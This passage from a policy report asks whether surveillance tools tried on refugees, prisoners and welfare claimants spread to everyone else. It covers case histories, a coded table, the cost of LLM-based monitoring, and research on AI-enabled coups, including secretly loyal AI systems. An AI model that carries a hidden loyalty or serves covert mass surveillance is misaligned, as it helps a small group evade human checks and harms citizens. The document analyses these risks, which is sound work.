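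Objections in Britain stopped the cameras for a while. A Cambridge University study found the Essex cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the police stopped using them after 26 August 2025, and that the public learned of the pause from an audit by the data protection regulator. The police started using them again in April 2026. Corsight then announced 57 arrests and no false matches in 353,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. In Gaza, no independent study or regulator could make the army stop and check.

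Companies that sell security equipment often advertise that an army has tested it in battle. Corsight's link with Gaza may have hurt the company instead. AOAV's *Corsight’s crisis*, an article by a British campaign group, lists five senior staff who have reportedly left since 2024 and quotes an anonymous investor who said that nobody wanted to be associated with human rights controversies. One unnamed investor is weak evidence, and the group wants police to drop the company.

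### Who buys surveillance AI, and when?

A single sale can't show whether repressive governments drive the export trade. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues, covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which sellers from 36 countries supplied buyers in 136. The economists started with a list of surveillance projects from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They then searched company websites and news reports for more deals, using software to find them and people to check each one. Sellers from China made 250 of the deals and sellers from the United States made 215.

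The economists divided the buying countries into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies. Mature democracies bought more in absolute numbers, averaging about 18 deals each among the 100 largest economies, against eight or nine for the others. But mature democracies are richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind, so the study compares trade in surveillance AI with trade in products such as robots and genomic equipment.

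China sells its other advanced products about equally to autocracies and weak democracies and to other countries, but its surveillance AI is 22 percentage points more likely to go to the first group. The margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the bias could be small or very large. American exports show no such bias.

When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), the country's chance of buying surveillance AI from China that same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest, which makes it more likely that unrest prompted them. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States. The economists suggest that Chinese products suit these buyers because Chinese police had also wanted them for dealing with unrest, and their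 earlier research on unrest and face recognition inside China supports this.

Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw the quality of their elections decline. Only one of 21 heavy buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light buyers. The economists don't claim that the cameras kept autocrats in power. A ruler who decides to crush the opposition may buy cameras and also harass rival candidates and censor the press. Elections would then get worse even if the cameras never worked. The same governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest, which fits this explanation.

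Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a similar decline in elections, though the estimate is less certain. To test whether the purchases caused the decline, researchers would need an event that affected which countries received the technology for reasons unrelated to their politics, such as a factory fire that delayed half the deliveries.

The data also can't show that the exported tools were first used on Uyghurs. The study counts deals by country and doesn't record whom the seller's government first used each product on. One of its examples, a Huawei "Safe City" project in Laos, dates from 2015, the year before CETC announced its Xinjiang contract. China was exporting surveillance tools before the IJOP existed, and police in ordinary Chinese cities already used much of the equipment it sold.

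### Abroad more than at home

Israel has used a counter-terrorism tool on its own citizens at least once. In March 2020 the government let the Shin Bet, its internal security agency, trace Covid-19 contacts with a secret database of phone locations. The agency had built the database to prevent attacks, but it already held the records of almost everyone in Israel, so the government was putting existing data on its citizens to a new use. A year later the Supreme Court largely restricted the tracking to people who wouldn't cooperate with contact tracers. No court has issued a similar ruling on the use of Blue Wolf on Palestinians in the West Bank.

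Red Wolf, the Gaza system and the IJOP are not known to have spread to the majority in a comparable way. The evidence of spread to foreign buyers is better, because Corsight supplied an army in Gaza and then a police force in Essex. The two clearly share a supplier and may share an algorithm, but the Essex police did not adopt the catalogue of a whole population, the compulsory scans or the power to detain people without explanation.

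## How strong is the pattern once failures and counterexamples are counted?

Most of the tools described so far came to public attention because somebody had used them on refugees, prisoners or an occupied population. That makes them a poor test of whether tools first used on such people later spread to everyone else. Reporters have a story when a tool moves from a refugee camp to an airport, but usually not when an agency tries one in a camp and quietly stops paying for it. And when a tool is first used on football fans, hardly anyone compares it with the ones that started in camps.

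### Eight good stories

Suppose that governments and companies introduce 40 monitoring tools, and that we can follow all of them for long enough to see what happens.

| Invented example | Spread | Did not spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First used on groups with weak political voice | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| First used on other people | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Forty per cent of the tools in each row spread, so in these data the starting place does not predict whether a tool will spread. But a writer looking for tools that spread from weak groups to everyone else will find eight, each with dates, a contract and people who suffered from it, and those are enough to fill a book.

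Failures also often go unrecorded. If reporters cover every tool that spreads but only a quarter of those that don't, the first row shrinks to eight that spread and three that didn't. A careful reader who counts all eleven will conclude that tools tried on weak groups spread 73 per cent of the time, almost double the true rate. Counting the second row would reveal the mistake, because it would also come out at 73 per cent, but few people who write about surveillance have a reason to count it.

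Even a complete count of 40 tools would be weak evidence unless the difference between the rows were large. For example, 12 of the 20 tools in the first row might spread, compared with 8 of the 20 in the second. That would seem to support the spread claim, but if the starting place made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, about a third of the time.

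### Tools that began with other people

On 28 January 2001, hidden cameras scanned the faces of people coming through the turnstiles at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Cameras Scanned Crowd at Super Bowl for Criminals* (2001) put their number at 100,000, while Time's *Welcome to the Snooper Bowl* counted 72,000 spectators. Computers compared the faces with police and FBI files and picked out 19 people with criminal histories, none of them significant according to the Tampa authorities, and the police arrested nobody.

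People who attend the Super Bowl tend to have money, and most of them can vote. They didn't object when they entered because nobody had told them about the cameras. In the model of political cost, secrecy has the same effect as political weakness until somebody finds out, so an agency that can hide a tool has less need to test it on people who can't complain.

Face recognition was in use before the Super Bowl. *Super Bowl Surveillance* (Woodward, 2001), a paper for the research organisation RAND, lists several other uses. West Virginia had been checking driving licence applicants for duplicates since 1998, Mexico had searched its voter roll for people registered twice, and casinos used the technology to spot card counters. Drivers, voters and gamblers are not politically weak as groups. But Woodward also mentions an Israeli system that checked Palestinian workers at border crossings. He doesn't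 say when it started, so Palestinians could conceivably have been the first people the technology was used on.

Tampa's police tried again on the streets. The ACLU (2001) complained that by July 2001 they had connected face recognition to cameras that filmed thousands of residents and visitors. IAPP's *This week in privacy history* (2010) reports that this didn't work either. By 2010, the police were instead photographing drivers they had stopped for traffic violations and comparing them with 7.5 million mug shots, which had led to more than 500 arrests. Tampa's police therefore used face recognition on crowds before they used it on stopped drivers, the opposite of the order that the spread claim predicts.

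Bulk collection of phone records also began with a mixed group. From 1992, the US Drug Enforcement Administration and the Justice Department logged nearly all calls from the United States to as many as 116 countries that they linked to drug trafficking, including Canada and Mexico, according to a USA Today investigation summarised by The Intercept (2015). Immigrants probably phone abroad more often than others, so the logs must have contained many of their calls, but they also covered other people who called these countries, such as a banker phoning Toronto.

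The drug agency searched the records for links between Americans and foreign traffickers, then let other agencies search them for other kinds of investigation. ABA Journal's *Under AG Barr, phone surveillance program began in '92 without legal review* adds that the Justice Department's inspector general found no evidence that incoming officials, including most attorneys general, discussed the legal issues when they learned of the programme.

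Democracy Now!'s *Blueprint for Post-9/11 Surveillance* describes the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) phone programme as the model for the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records, which began in 2001. So the NSA's programme had a forerunner that covered fewer people, but that one covered them because they phoned abroad, not because they claimed benefits like Eubanks's Dorothy. Attorney General Eric Holder shut down the DEA programme in September 2013, three months after Edward Snowden's first leaks about the NSA.

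The first people to unlock a phone by face were buyers of expensive phones. Google added the feature to Android in 2011, and some early versions would unlock for a photograph of the owner. Apple followed in November 2017 with a $999 phone. This is face verification, and Apple says the owner's face template never leaves the device. Many people wouldn't call it surveillance, because the owner chooses to use it and nobody else sees the result, so it is a poor counterexample to a claim about monitoring. It counts more against the idea that the public gets used to face recognition because governments first made it normal at borders and in camps. Hundreds of millions of people got used to it by unlocking their phones with it instead of typing passcodes.

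In August 2018, only nine months after Apple released Face ID, FBI agents in Ohio who had a search warrant made a suspect unlock his iPhone with his face.

The price of spyware helps explain who is targeted first. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone, copies its messages and can switch on its microphone. In 2016 the New York Times reported that NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten phones, which comes to $115,000 per phone including installation. No government would pay that much per person to watch everyone in a refugee camp, but one might well pay it to hear what an opposition leader is planning.

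Mexico was an early customer, from 2011, and reportedly used Pegasus to hunt drug traffickers, including Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later showed that by 2015 somebody was also using it against Mexican journalists and anti-corruption campaigners. In 2021 it infected the phone of Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. Guzmán had little public sympathy but a lot of money, and the later targets were worth watching because they had unusually strong voices. The model of political cost easily explains this if the benefit of watching a person can rise faster than the risk as that person's influence grows.

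Spyware may now be moving towards groups with less political voice. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reactivated a contract for the spyware Graphite in August 2025, long after governments had used such software against reporters.

### What stopped three systems

Ross McNutt, an Air Force engineer, developed the Baltimore plane's camera system for the Iraq war and later founded Persistent Surveillance Systems to sell it to police. Fortune (2016) reports that the company tested it in Juárez in Mexico, Compton in California and Dayton in Ohio, where public resistance ended the programme.

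A company gave Baltimore's police a free trial of its surveillance plane, and the police told nobody. The plane flew for 30 days in January and February 2016 and another 60 from June to August, according to The Outline. The press revealed the flights that August, and the police stopped them after an outcry. The company hoped to use Baltimore to market the plane across the country, according to the Pulitzer Center, but the police had kept such bad records that nobody could judge the results. The footage may have helped to close one of about 100 murder cases.

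The plane returned openly in 2020. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit described how the surveillance worked in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Cameras on several aircraft took one picture a second, each covering about 32 square miles. Together they captured around 90 per cent of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared as a single pixel, so nobody could recognise a face. But after a shooting, an analyst could track the pixels to see where people had come from, where they went and whom they met. Cameras and number-plate readers on the ground could then help to identify them.

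In 2016 the planes had filmed mostly Black neighbourhoods, and by 2020 they were filming almost everybody. Within Baltimore, surveillance therefore spread as the spread claim predicts, over four years. Some residents welcomed the flights. Katzenstein notes that murders had risen from around 200 a year to around 350, and supporters asked what better option the city had. A charitable foundation, Arnold Ventures, paid for the pilot, so the city council's budget was no obstacle.

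The pilot ended on 31 October 2020 with mixed results. A new mayor who had publicly opposed it took office in December, and the city cancelled the contract in February 2021. The city's lawyer then argued that the appeals court had nothing left to decide. The judges disagreed, because the police still had 14.2 per cent of the images, linked to about 200 cases. That June they held by eight votes to seven that searching the data without a warrant was unconstitutional. If the police had deleted everything, they might have avoided a precedent that now binds federal courts in Maryland and four other states. Publicity had ended the first trial. The second ended because of an election and weak results, and the court's ruling made a third much harder.

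In the Netherlands, judges directly stopped SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system that searched government records for people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces SyRI to projects that officials ran years before a law on it existed. In 2005, one project compared the water bills of welfare claimants in 65 municipalities with where and how they said they lived. When the data protection authority objected, investigators moved such comparisons into an environment they called the "black box".

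A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies asked the minister to run one. One organisation joined their files and replaced names with codes. The software then gave each person points for suspicious signs, with more points for less likely ones, and marked anyone above a secret threshold as a potential hit. Government analysts reviewed the hits, and anyone they did not rule out could be listed, without ever hearing of it, in a risk report that officials could use for two years.

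The law allowed officials to use SyRI against tax fraud and illegal employment as well as benefit fraud, and didn't confine it to poor areas. Yet the government admitted in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". This is better evidence that political voice matters than most of the border cases provide, because tax fraud happens in rich districts too. The minister replied that neighbourhood projects also aimed to improve living conditions and offer people care. But officials who search only poor districts will find fraud only there, and the results will seem to justify the choice.

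In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life, because neither the people affected nor the judges could check how the model worked. The judges objected to the secrecy and the missing safeguards, but not to linking records as such. They accepted that welfare fraud alone cost between half a billion and a billion euros, and that fighting it justified some intrusion.

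Welfare claimants won this case with the help of people who had more political say. The plaintiffs included a council that represents claimants, along with lawyers, privacy groups, an association of psychotherapy practices and two well-known writers. The country's largest trade union federation, FNV, joined them.

The government kept linking records for other purposes. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) announced a law, in force since 1 March 2025, that covers four existing partnerships that work on matters such as organised crime and money laundering. Computable reports that FNV and the claimants' council oppose the law, which opponents call the "Big Brother law". Officials who exchange people's data must tell them, which SyRI's rules didn't require. The new law counts only as a related practice because it isn't a direct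 successor to SyRI and doesn't target welfare claimants.

The third case was much smaller. In September 2022, Northeastern University in Boston put heat sensors under the desks of PhD students and other researchers to measure how often the desks were used. Silverman reports in *NU administration removes occupancy sensors in ISEC* that the university had promised not to identify anyone. But the desks were assigned, so anybody who knew a desk was occupied also knew who was probably sitting there.

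Some of the desks belonged to a cybersecurity and privacy laboratory. Within hours, a student named Xenia Dragon was using a radio to receive the sensors' unencrypted signals. More than 250 people signed a letter of protest in a day. Students pulled the devices off the desks and arranged them to spell "NO!". In *It's Not Science, Just Surveillance (and it's Under Your Desk)*, von Hippel (2022) writes that the senior administrator in charge said the study needed no ethics review because the sensors detected any heat source, not humans in particular. The administrator withdrew the sensors on 6 October, ten days after the installation date Silverman gives.

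Cory Doctorow, in a passage reposted in *Don't spy on a privacy lab* (Dissent, 2022), celebrated this as a victory over his "shitty technology adoption curve". It was a victory, but it fits the curve badly, because the curve is supposed to start with people who can't fight back and Northeastern chose people who could quickly reverse engineer the device. They weren't the first targets either, since in January 2016 the Daily Telegraph, a London newspaper, had put similar sensors under its journalists' desks. It removed them the same day, after the journalists complained and another news site reported it.

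How long each system lasted seems to depend as much on who knew about it as on who was watched. The students could see the sensors and needed ten days to end their use. The Dutch checks on welfare claimants ran for about 15 years, from the water-bill project to the judgment. The drug agency's collection of phone records lasted longest, at 21 years, although it covered senators and company directors who phoned abroad. Political voice helps only people who know they are being watched. Sellers understand this too, and Pluralistic notes that Interguard, the bossware vendor, designed its product so that an employer can install it without the worker's knowledge.

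### Fifteen tools in one table

A fair test needs a list of tools compiled without knowing where they were used. Researchers built the existing datasets for other purposes. Beraja and colleagues' dataset covers export deals, not first uses. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) links more than 19,000 computer-vision papers to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Among the papers cited by patents, the share that contributed to at least one surveillance patent rose from 50 per cent in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s. This is good evidence that computer-vision research feeds surveillance, but patents describe what an invention could do, not whom it was used to watch.

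The table below is a rougher substitute. Its coding is original to this report, and the 15 tools are not a random sample, since nearly all are here because somebody had already written about them. "Wide" means the tool, its data or a direct successor reached large numbers of ordinary people outside the group first watched, even if somebody stopped it later. "Limited" means it didn't. A dash means nothing is known. The first eight tools count as starting with people who had weak political voice, and the last seven as starting with others.

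| Tool | First group | Earlier use elsewhere | Next group | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official fingerprinting | Pensioners, deed registrants and prisoners in Bengal, 1877 | Herschel's acquaintances, as a hobby | Prisoners in London, 1895 | 18 | Wide |
| Ankle monitors | A man on probation, 1983 | – | People awaiting trial, late 1980s | About 5 | Limited |
| SAVE status checks | Immigrants seeking benefits, late 1980s | – | Suspected non-citizens on Florida's voter roll, 2012 | About 25 | Wide |
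| DNA databases | Convicted offenders, about 1990 | – | People under arrest, then detained migrants from 2020 | 30 to migrants | Limited |
| Iris search of a central database | People expelled from the Emirates, 2001 | Frequent flyers at Schiphol, 2001, without a central search | Travellers arriving in the Emirates, by 2002 | About 1 | Wide |
| EURODAC | Asylum seekers and irregular migrants, 2003 | Police fingerprint files | Other migrants, 2026 | 23 | Limited |
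| City-filming aircraft | Iraqis under occupation, 2000s | – | Residents of American and Mexican cities | Under 10 | Wide; stopped in Baltimore, 2021 |
| SyRI and its forerunners | Dutch welfare claimants, 2005 | – | Residents of poor districts, from 2008 | 3 | Limited; stopped 2020 |
| Bulk phone records | People phoning abroad from the US, 1992 | – | Phone users inside the US, 2001 | 9 | Wide; later stopped |
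| Searching a database by face | West Virginia drivers, 1998 | Perhaps Palestinian workers | Super Bowl crowd, 2001 | 3 | Wide |
| Phone unlocking by face | Android phone buyers, 2011 | Computer log-ins | iPhone buyers, 2017 | 6 | Wide |
| CBP's face-matching service | Air passengers, 2015 | Police phones in San Diego | People stopped by ICE, 2025 | 10 | Wide |
| Pegasus spyware | Drug suspects in Mexico, 2011 | – | Journalists and campaigners, by 2015 | About 4 | Limited |
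| iBorderCtrl lie detector | Travellers in an EU pilot, by 2019 | – | None | – | Limited; dropped |
| Desk sensors | Journalists in London, 2016 | Probably other offices | PhD students in Boston, 2022 | 6 | Limited; removed |

Four of the eight tools that started with weak groups (50 per cent) spread widely, compared with four of the seven that started with other people (57 per cent). On this coding, starting with a weak group doesn't make a tool more likely to spread.

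The result is the same if tools that were later stopped don't count as having spread. That excludes the aircraft and the phone records, so three of the eight tools that started with weak groups spread, compared with three of the seven others. Adding three tools from the earlier cases to the original count, which includes stopped tools, slightly weakens the claim about spread. American welfare cards and Xinjiang's IJOP both started with weak groups and stayed limited, while number-plate cameras started with British drivers and spread widely. The count would then be four of ten compared with five of eight.

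### Recoding the doubtful cases

A reader could reasonably classify several of these cases the other way, usually by defining "the tool" differently. If an iris camera counts as the same tool with or without a central database, Schiphol's frequent flyers may have come first. If Mobile Fortify is a separate tool from the matching service behind it, its first targets were people whom immigration agents wanted to identify. The phone-records programme could count as surveillance of immigrants, and face searches may have started with Palestinian workers.

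Other changes would favour the opposite view. Drug suspects have little public sympathy, and the border lie detector was meant partly for asylum seekers, so both limited tools could move to the weak group. Desk sensors could also count as wide, because many other employers use them.

| Coding | Weak group first: spread widely | Others first: spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
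| Frequent flyers count as first for iris scanning | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Mobile Fortify counts as a separate tool | 5 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| Every doubtful case favours the spread claim | 7 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Every doubtful case goes against it | 3 of 9 | 6 of 6 |

Someone who believes that tools spread from the weak to everyone else can therefore get 64 per cent against 25, and a sceptic can get 33 per cent against 100, without either misreporting any dates. Even the believer's result is weak evidence, since chance would produce a gap that big in the claim's favour more than one time in five. Chance is a less likely explanation for the sceptic's gap, but that gap depends on resolving every doubt in the same direction. With only 15 tools, the result depends more on the coder's judgement than on the history.

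The evidence for the first-use claim is stronger, though the sample is biased in its favor. Eight of the 15 tools were first used on people with little political voice, and the count could be anywhere from 7 to 13 depending on how the doubtful cases are classified. Half would be a striking share in a random sample, because prisoners, asylum seekers and welfare claimants are a small minority in any rich country. But these cases come largely from people who were looking for surveillance of refugees and prisoners.

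## What does the pattern imply for the use of AI to concentrate power?

A surveillance tool can help a small group take control of a country even if the tool is never used on the general public. Power is concentrated when such a group gains control over a state or society and the checks on it disappear. The group most needs to watch the few people who could stop it. The Pegasus spyware, for example, was used on reporters and a prime minister but not on ordinary phone users in general. So even if tools first used on refugees and prisoners are no more likely than others to be used on everyone, those first uses could still make it easier to seize power.

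### The price of listening to everyone

Rulers who wanted to watch a whole population used to need many people to do it, and those people could refuse, leak or get tired. In 2014, 43 veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit, signed a public letter refusing to take part in spying on Palestinians. A single contractor, Edward Snowden, exposed the NSA's programmes. An LLM may also decline a task, but whoever trains it has a lot of influence over which tasks it declines.

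Suppose a million people each speak on the phone for 20 minutes a day. Listening to recordings of one day's calls would take about 333,000 hours, or nearly 42,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At $100 a shift, that would cost about $4.2 million.

At 150 words a minute, the same speech comes to 3 billion words, or roughly 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that LLMs process and companies charge for. In 2025, companies charged from about $0.10 per million tokens for a small model to about $3 for a much better one. Speech recognition software has to turn the recordings into text first, which cost between 4 and 36 cents an hour.

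| One day's speech from a million people | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 42,000 shifts | $4.2 million |
| Speech recognition | 333,000 hours | $13,000 to $120,000 |
| An LLM reading the transcripts | 4 billion tokens | $400 to $12,000 |

Software would therefore do the job for a thirtieth to a three-hundredth of the price. Most of that money would go on transcription, and a government that ran free software on its own computers could pay less.

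East Germany, which had about 16 million people, is the usual example of a heavily watched society. In 1989 its security ministry, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people, or one for every 180 residents, and also had well over 100,000 informers. To hear 20 minutes a day from every resident, it would have needed about 670,000 listeners on shift each day, seven times its entire staff. (Most East German homes didn't have a telephone, which would have saved some effort.)

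The calculation leaves out the hardest parts, because a government has to get hold of speech before software can process it. Phone companies can hand over calls, but encrypted messages are difficult to read without breaking into a phone, and people still talk in person. Prisons were an easy place to start because their phone companies already recorded nearly every call.

Software also makes mistakes that people have to deal with. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, police would get a thousand false leads a day for every million residents. If checking each lead took an officer one day, that would occupy a thousand officers. This would be far fewer than the Stasi's staff of about 5,700 per million residents, but the government would still depend on a lot of people.

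A government that used AI to watch people would depend on human staff even more when it wanted to act. Xinjiang's police had a computer system to pick out suspects, but the regional government still sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents. The Stasi knew a great deal about the East German opposition in 1989, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces held their fire. A month later the Berlin Wall was open. Cheaper surveillance would not have solved the government's problem, which was that it depended on those forces to stop the march.

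### Face recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government keep control comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who later studied China's surveillance exports. The paper examined whether face recognition helped Chinese officials control unrest, and whether controlling unrest helped the companies that sold the technology.

They used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 companies that made face recognition software. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 of those deals.

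When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. The link may not be causal, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software.

The economists used the weather to separate the two, because it can keep people off the streets and the police can't control it. They took 18 measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, and used an algorithm to find the combinations that best predicted where unrest would break out on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest traced to the weather led to an even larger rise in purchases, of more than a third of a standard deviation. When they left out the unrest elsewhere, the weather didn't predict purchases, so it doesn't seem to make police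 buy software for some other reason.

Finding out whether the software worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protests. The economists say they can't estimate its effect on unrest directly, so they tested whether weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect in prefectures whose police already had more face recognition.

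An extra standard deviation of police face recognition cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, or by about half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect richer or better-run cities. "It suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest," Martin Beraja said in Dizikes's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (2023).

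The estimate of a quarter is fairly uncertain, and two of its four versions are not statistically significant by the usual standard. Police departments that bought a lot of software may also have changed in ways the economists couldn't see, for example by arresting organisers sooner. The economists don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The Communist Party already had nearly unchecked power when the study began, so the results bear much more on how a government keeps power than on how somebody gets it.

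The study also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought the software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the only measured evidence that AI lets a government control people with a smaller staff.

The companies also benefited. The economists looked at firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-average unrest. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. In most versions of the analysis, they gained more than firms that won contracts from other public bodies in similar places.

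So police who wanted to control protests were also paying to develop software for shops and offices, which strengthened the suppliers. But this cycle didn't depend on testing the tools on a minority first. It occurred in prefectures across China, and the result for software firms was much the same when the economists left out contracts from Xinjiang.

### What a trial on refugees could give a future autocrat

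A leader who wanted to watch political opponents would need data about them, staff who knew how to use the tools, and some legal authority. A public already used to surveillance would also help. People who worry about trying these tools first on groups with little political voice argue that each trial supplies some of this while most voters aren't paying attention, so the system is ready for a leader with worse intentions than the officials who built it.

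The data from these trials would be the least useful part for concentrating power. A database of asylum seekers' fingerprints wouldn't help a government follow a judge. SAVE, the American system for checking immigrants' status, became a check on tens of millions of voters only when officials connected it to Social Security records, which the government had been collecting from nearly everybody since the 1930s. In that case, checking immigrants gave the government a search system and a reason to use it, but not the data on voters.

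The argument about staff is more convincing. American immigration agents learned to scan strangers' faces while looking for people to deport, and within months they were photographing citizens who had come to watch them. An agent who has scanned a thousand faces may not see much difference between the two groups. However, AI seems to reduce the number of trained people a government needs, judging by the hiring figures from China. If that continues, a leader will gain less from inheriting experienced staff.

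The law can help officials justify a surveillance tool or stop them from using it. ICE used its power to check immigration status to justify scanning anyone its agents couldn't identify. But when Dutch claimants challenged SyRI, the judges struck down the law behind it, and Baltimore's surveillance plane led to a ruling that protects residents of five states. A leader who wants more power may benefit most when no court rules at all. People in a refugee camp rarely sue, so officials can use a tool there for years and then describe it as normal practice, although no court has examined it.

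There is little evidence that testing surveillance on refugees or prisoners makes the public accept it, and voters can't get used to surveillance they haven't noticed.

A leader wouldn't need all four of these advantages. Immigration enforcement in the United States comes closest to providing several at once, since the Department of Homeland Security has the app, the agents, a claim to legal authority and photographs that it keeps for 15 years. By its own account, the department has also used face recognition on protesters, which shows how surveillance of a group with little political voice can extend to a government's critics.

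The department could have got the technology without starting with migrants, because its matching service began with air passengers and local police already had similar tools. But it would then have had more trouble finding a legal reason to put thousands of agents with scanning apps on the streets of Minneapolis. Some governments don't need such a reason. Officials in Zhengzhou stopped bank customers from protesting by changing the colour of their health codes, on a system that had covered the general public from the start.

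### Watching the people at the top

The political scientist Milan Svolik found that government insiders removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Popular uprisings removed only 32. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power therefore has good reason to watch generals, ministers, judges and rivals first, and could do so without ever watching refugees.

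Monitoring a country's most important people would never have been expensive. Listening to 5,000 people for 20 minutes each a day takes about 1,700 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. An LLM could read each day's transcripts for between $2 and $60, but even a small secret police force could manage the listening, and a leader could easily have paid for it.

The advantage of software would be secrecy. Any of the 208 listeners might warn a friend in the army or sell what they heard to a rival, so the leader would have to watch them too. With software, perhaps three or four people would need to know. AI therefore makes it affordable to watch a population and easier to hide surveillance of an elite.

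In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at work such as developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to stage a coup with such systems, and that this could happen even in an established democracy.

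*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, so both can stop a coup by refusing. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. The paper describes three ways AI could give a small group control. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system that everyone else trusts, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

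None of this requires a trial on people with little political voice. A secret loyalty would probably enter a system during its development, inside a company or a government laboratory, where no migrant or prisoner would come across it.

In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson describes three routes to a coup. Someone could take over the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own army, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances from within. Trials on weak groups are more relevant to the third route, because such a leader works through existing agencies and laws, and an immigration service with new tools and broad powers would be useful to them. Nobody has yet used AI systems in these ways, so Davidson's reasoning can show how a coup might happen but not how likely it is.

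### Did AI monitor American civil servants?

One reported case, if true, would fit the objection well. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* cited two unnamed people with knowledge of DOGE, the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led for President Trump. They said officials had told some government employees that DOGE was using AI to search at least one agency's communications for hostility to Trump and his agenda.

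Reuters reported that Trump's appointees told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the software would look for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The Guardian quoted an unnamed employee who said managers had passed this on to staff at a meeting.

The EPA told The Daily Beast that the story was "categorically false" and that it was not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings or calendar entries. That list doesn't include emails or chat messages. Earlier, the agency had said only that it wasn't using AI in the personnel decisions it made with DOGE, which, as Common Dreams pointed out, didn't directly address the question. According to Silicon UK, Reuters also heard that DOGE relied heavily on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, but could not establish how the team used it.

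Similar reports came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, and EPIC (2025) opened an investigation into both agencies. There is better evidence that staff heard a warning than that any software was reading their messages. A warning costs no money and may have been enough to make them careful.

If the monitoring happened, it targeted people with votes, lawyers and trade unions, and DOGE isn't known to have tried the same tool on anyone weaker first. But employers had been using bossware for years, and American civil servants have never had much privacy on government computers.

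### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American government and Anthropic, which makes the LLM Claude, have also been arguing in court over who decides whether an LLM may be used to watch citizens. Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans".

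The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

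Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label.

Anthropic based its case partly on what Claude could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The company also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

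Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). On this view, the restriction protected nobody, and the dispute was really about whether a company could overrule elected leaders and the officers under them. A Pentagon memo also raised practical doubts about whether Anthropic could be trusted to keep its software working, because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

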